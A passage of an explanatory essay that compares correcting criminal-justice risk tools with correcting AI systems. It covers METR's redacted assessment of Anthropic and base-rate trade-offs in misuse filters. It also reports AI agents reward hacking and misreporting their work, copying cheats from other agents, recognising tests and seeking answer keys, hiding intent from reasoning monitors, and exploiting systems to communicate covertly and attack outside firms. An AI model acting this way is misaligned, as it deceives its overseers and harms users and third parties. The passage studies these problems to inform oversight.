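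The closest equivalent for a general-purpose AI company is a 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

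METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the test scores included those of unreleased models, although METR neither requested nor received access to these models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through.

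The estimates below come from METR and from the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. A figure of 2 means that progress is twice as fast as before.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, central estimate | just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
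| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, like the difference between two defendants whose scores fall just on either side of a cut point. The public report put Anthropic clearly below the threshold, while the private one called it plausible that the company was already above it. METR could point out this discrepancy only because it had read both reports.

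The public can check much less. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to say when this affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes forecasts, details of bottlenecks and estimates of progress in algorithms. Readers therefore cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

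Anthropic said the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than Northpointe had for hiding the COMPAS weights, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could spread the risk that METR was assessing. But the details were also commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged both points and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable when it cannot publish everything, but this works only to the extent that the public can trust the evaluator.

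METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission to do this work and noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's next step, announcing that it had met the threshold, is encouraging but hard to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it did not think this model met the threshold. It made its announcement the next day, in a filing for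 its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision rested on the models it expects to build and the general pace of its progress, not on "what we have observed from current models".

METR's report may have influenced the decision, but the timing does not prove it. An earlier version of the filing already said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had also criticised the company before, but the problem continued. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Six months later, METR was again questioning how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

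Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluation rests largely on its own promises, including a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than a promise to act on what evaluators find. The redactions also make it harder for others to press the company to act, because outsiders who disagree with its response cannot use the evidence that METR saw.

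### Some trade-offs are choices that retraining cannot remove

The dispute over COMPAS led to proofs that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy several measures of fairness at once when groups have different base rates. The same mathematics applies to misuse filters, classifiers that flag seemingly harmful requests to an AI system, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests (0.9%) would be harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. COMPAS had much higher rates of both kinds of error in Broward County, but more than half of the defendants it flagged were later rearrested.

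Now suppose harmful requests are ten times as common among computer security questions as among everyday questions, and the filter has the same error rates for both.

| Per million requests | Everyday questions | Security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless and flagged | 9,999 | 9,990 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 8.7% |

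The error rates are equal, but a flag is less likely to be right for an everyday question than for a security question. The company could retrain the filter so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless everyday questions and still catches 95% of the harmful ones. A flag would then be right 8.7% of the time for both subjects, but a harmless security question would be ten times as likely to be flagged as a harmless everyday one. If further training cut the false alarm rate for security questions to 0.1% as well, the error rates would be equal again, but flags would be right 49% of the time for security questions and 8.7% of the time for everyday ones. Each round of retraining improves the filter but leaves one of the measures unequal, so someone at the company has to decide which inequality is acceptable.

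The company also has to decide what happens after a flag. If it suspends the account behind every flagged request, it will suspend about 105 harmless users for each harmful one, assuming each request comes from a different person. It could instead send flagged requests to a slower second check. If that check confirms 90% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so 46% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the share of harmful requests caught drops from 95% to about 86%. A milder response, as Green proposed for risk scores, reduces the harm of a false alarm without changing the filter.

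Missed requests are also hard to find. The filter misses five harmful requests in a million, and these are among nearly 990,000 that it did not flag. A reviewer picking unflagged requests at random would have to read about 198,000 to expect to find one. The company can measure the 95% figure on its own test cases but will struggle to confirm it in real use.

The theorem applies only to predictions of a yes-or-no event, with a flag or probability for each case and groups in which the event occurs at different rates. A request, for example, is either harmful or not, at least once someone has defined harm. But when a language model writes a business plan or comforts a grieving person, there is no single event to predict, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate for the answer.

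Goals can still conflict in open-ended work. OpenAI has to choose how much weight to give each reward signal, and in April 2025 pleasing users conflicted with candour. But no proof shows that a model users like more must be less candid, and better training might make a model both more candid and better liked. A company that cites the impossibility theorem to excuse a flattering chatbot is therefore misusing it.

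### Planning corrections for an incomplete objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that developers usually cannot avoid later corrections by specifying the objective properly at the start. It compares an AI system's objective to a contract between an employer and a worker. Employers depend on workers who may have different aims, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Employers try to align those aims with their own through a contract that states what the worker must do and what the employer will pay. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which states what should happen in every possible situation. In practice, contracts usually leave gaps, and perhaps they always must.

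Suppose a café pays a cleaner to mop the floor by eight every morning. The contract does not mention gas leaks, but a cleaner who smells gas will stop mopping and warn someone, because law, custom and common sense supply what the contract leaves out. An AI system rewarded only for clean floors has no such reason to stop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use these outside sources, as people do when a contract does not cover a situation.

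The argument also matters for systems that can't yet do this reliably. If a system's objective will have gaps, its owner should decide before launch who can stop the system, what evidence would be enough to justify stopping it, and what will replace it. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to, so the full withdrawal took about a day. The Dutch probation service had no replacement ready for OxRec and kept using it for seven months after inspectors reported their first findings.

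A plan for corrections can itself have gaps. California's testing law for pretrial tools does not specify how bad a result must be before an agency has to act. Anthropic set a threshold in advance, a doubling of the pace of progress, but some measures of that pace came out above the threshold and others below it. A more useful rule would also specify which measure to use and what to do when the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

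One weakness of the comparison with contracts is that it can make every failure look like an unavoidable gap in the rules. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery before the April update, but the company trained the model with signals that worked against this rule and launched it without testing for flattery. Such a test might have prevented the failure, but a more complete set of rules would not have.

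## Where does the comparison with more capable systems fail?

A risk assessment tool does nothing until someone fills in its items, and the same answers always give the same score. Many newer AI systems are agents, in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent may behave differently when someone tests it, when it sees what other agents have done, or after its developer retrains it to fix something else. Most of the differences make agents harder to correct. The main exception is speed, because a developer can test an agent thousands of times in a day and replace it at once.

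### Reading a points table and reading a model

PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in US federal prisons, has 60 sets of points, and the reviewers found its misprints by comparing them with the developers' code. Even a small language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and no single weight stands for a factor such as age or an earlier conviction. Anyone can download this model and list every weight, but the list would not show how the model will answer a question.

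Researchers can still look for signs of a particular idea in the numbers a model computes as it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B had permission to cheat on a programming test. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 after it saw another agent's cheat marked as accepted, and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, and the result covers one idea in one small model, so it is only a rough hint. By contrast, a reader of PATTERN's tables can reproduce any prisoner's score exactly.

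This advantage only helps if someone does the reading. OxRec's formula was public for years while the Dutch probation service's software calculated something else.

### Passing a test by defeating its purpose

Reward hacking hardly arises with a points table, but it is a risk with agents because training rewards whatever scores well, including work that fools the grader. Researchers often call it "cheating", which describes what the agent does without implying that it has human motives.

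*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on tasks like this. It tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

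| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in every run of five scenarios and never in the other 20 gets the same 20% score as one that cheats in a fifth of the runs in every scenario. The first model's developer can locate the fault, while the second model might cheat anywhere. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also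 sells private ones to AI developers.

Other tests give different rates. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. It cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception, and another in which they cheated less.

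Cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their skill by more than half. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them, and the remaining cheating shifted towards other methods.

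### Cheating that spreads between agents

An error in one county's risk assessment tool does not spread unless another county copies the tool. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating can spread between agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

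In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted each piece of work. The results below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
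| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The last row matters most for correction. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works. By contrast, when the Dutch probation service undid the swap in OxRec, the old formula no longer affected how the software calculated new scores.

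Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents did not get cheating neighbours purely at random, so some of that difference may have other causes. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

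Cheating does not always spread between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the results show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group, a problem that does not arise with a risk assessment tool.

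### Models that recognise a test

The Public Safety Assessment gives a defendant the same scores whether a court clerk or a researcher enters the facts, but a language model's answer depends on its entire input, which can include signs that it is being tested. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's work on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found that the model sometimes identified the test and tried to find the answer key. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, two of them successful. AISI has also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

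A hypothetical example shows why this matters for correction. An agent cheats in 10% of runs in ordinary use and in 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it recognises. Its developer retrains it to cheat less, but the retraining only makes it better at recognising tests. The agent then cheats less often in tests, while still cheating in 10% of runs in ordinary use.

| | Tests it recognises | Cheating measured in tests | Cheating in ordinary use |
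|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 2.8% | 10% |
| After retraining | 95% | 1.5% | 10% |

The developer sees the measured rate fall by almost half, although nothing has changed for users. A low rate in Gray Swan's tests could likewise mean that the model behaves well, that it recognises the tests, or both. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested. The evidence so far shows that some models recognise tests, but it does not show how much this lowers published cheating rates.

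One partial remedy is to study ordinary use. Rogero cites work by the research organisation Transluce, which searched records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases. This method is closer to revalidating a risk assessment tool on real cases, though someone still has to recognise the misconduct in the records.

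### Correcting one behaviour can change another

An agency that edits a points table can work out exactly which people the change affects. Suppose Owen's county deletes the item that adds one point for being out of work. Only people who are out of work and have a total of 3 or 6 points would drop a category. Owen has 6 points, so he would move from high to moderate risk. Refitting a whole table has wider effects, but PATTERN's reviewers could still count everyone whose category changed.

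Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because retraining adjusts many weights together and people can ask the model anything. Rogero recounts a harmless example that OpenAI explained in April 2026. OpenAI had built a reward signal to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The signal happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the habit. Slightly worse advice about medicines could spread in the same way and be much harder for users to notice than goblins.

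Retraining against cheating can even remove the evidence of it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues used an AI monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard on it, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. A corrected risk assessment tool cannot hide an error that remains in its points.

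Retraining can still help. Rogero reports that penalising particular kinds of cheating during training can reduce the behaviour, though not eliminate it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less in Gray Swan's tests than the older Claude Opus 5, although those tests cannot show which change in training was responsible. An agency that changes a points table can check the change itself, but a developer that retrains a model has to test many behaviours it never meant to alter.

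### What visible reasoning adds, and why it is weakening

Someone can read a language model's written reasoning and stop a plan before the model carries it out, which no risk assessment tool allows. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Such rationales help inspection considerably, but a monitor looking for one would have found none in the other 28% of episodes.

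In May 2026 AISI published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, on how oversight of AI could erode. The report drew partly on 25 expert interviews. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

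One of those properties is that models need to write down their steps to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is clear. A monitor can read less of a model's work when the model can do more of it without writing anything down.

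Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Even an agent's complete written reasoning may not give the real cause of its action. In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. Vaid trusted these explanations less than the experiments that changed only the label and measured how behaviour changed. Judges' stated reasons have the same weakness. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody could rerun the hearing to check.

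### Acting before anyone reviews the decision

A risk assessment tool only produces a score, and in most places a judge, an officer or a parole board decides what to do with it. In Louisiana, the score alone can bar a prisoner from seeking parole, but legislators chose that consequence in advance. An AI agent with access to the internet or to a company's systems can take actions that nobody has chosen or reviewed.

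AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened in one of its own cybersecurity tests. AISI had given agents internet access, and in a few runs they acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most testing by October.

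A more serious incident in July 2026 shows how a correction can fail when the system finds another way around it. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, first to exchange messages and later to control it. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed. It took away the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find answers to a test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, a person would need nearly five working weeks to read them all.

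METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. METR collects cases as it finds them, so the list cannot show how common such incidents are.

An operator can require a person to approve risky actions, which makes the agent's role more like that of a risk assessment tool. This takes time, and it works only if the person actually reviews the request. As with VioGén's risk levels, a high approval rate would not show how carefully people had reviewed the requests.

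### Tests that take hours instead of years

AI agents are much easier to correct than risk assessment tools when a fault shows up in the task itself. Outcomes for PATTERN and RisCanvi take years to observe, while an AI developer can run thousands of short tests in a day.

Repeated test runs make even rare faults measurable. If an agent cheats on average once in every 1,000 runs, 1,000 test runs give a 63% chance of catching it at least once, and 5,000 runs give a 99% chance. A prison service looking for an equally rare error in its forecasts would have to wait for thousands of releases, and then several years for the outcomes. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

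Developers can replace a more capable system just as quickly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. But this works only while the developer controls the model, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In Gray Swan's tests, each of the four models with downloadable weights cheated in at least 16% of runs.

Quick tests also don't shorten the wait for the events a system predicts. If a parole board used a language model to forecast reoffending, the developer could check in an afternoon whether the model gave consistent answers, but it would still take years to learn whether the people the board released had reoffended.

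### People who game risk assessment tools

An agent that games its test may seem similar to an older problem, because people also have reasons to game risk assessment tools. Police in San Francisco could choose heavier charges, US federal prisoners can choose programmes for the points, and Northpointe had a commercial interest in defending COMPAS. Most of this evidence shows that people had an incentive to game a tool, but not how often they did.

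A prisoner who takes a course only for the points is like an agent that satisfies a faulty test. Both are responding to a measure that can be met without achieving its purpose. Improving the rules can help in both cases. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty team record cheated in four of 68.

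The prisoner and the officer may adapt to a risk assessment tool, but they are outside its formula. A researcher can therefore hold the formula fixed and change only the charges, as Lum and colleagues did, to see how much the officers' choices mattered. With an AI agent, the system that needs correcting also adapts to the test. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a habit that training has strengthened can appear wherever people use the model, whereas police officers differ from one another. These problems add to an older one, since AI companies have commercial motives much like Northpointe's.

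Controlled experiments are easier to run on the model than on the people. Vaid could show 84 copies of an agent the same cheat, change only its label, and count how many cheated the same way. Nobody can put the same officer in front of the same suspect 84 times and change one word on the form each time.
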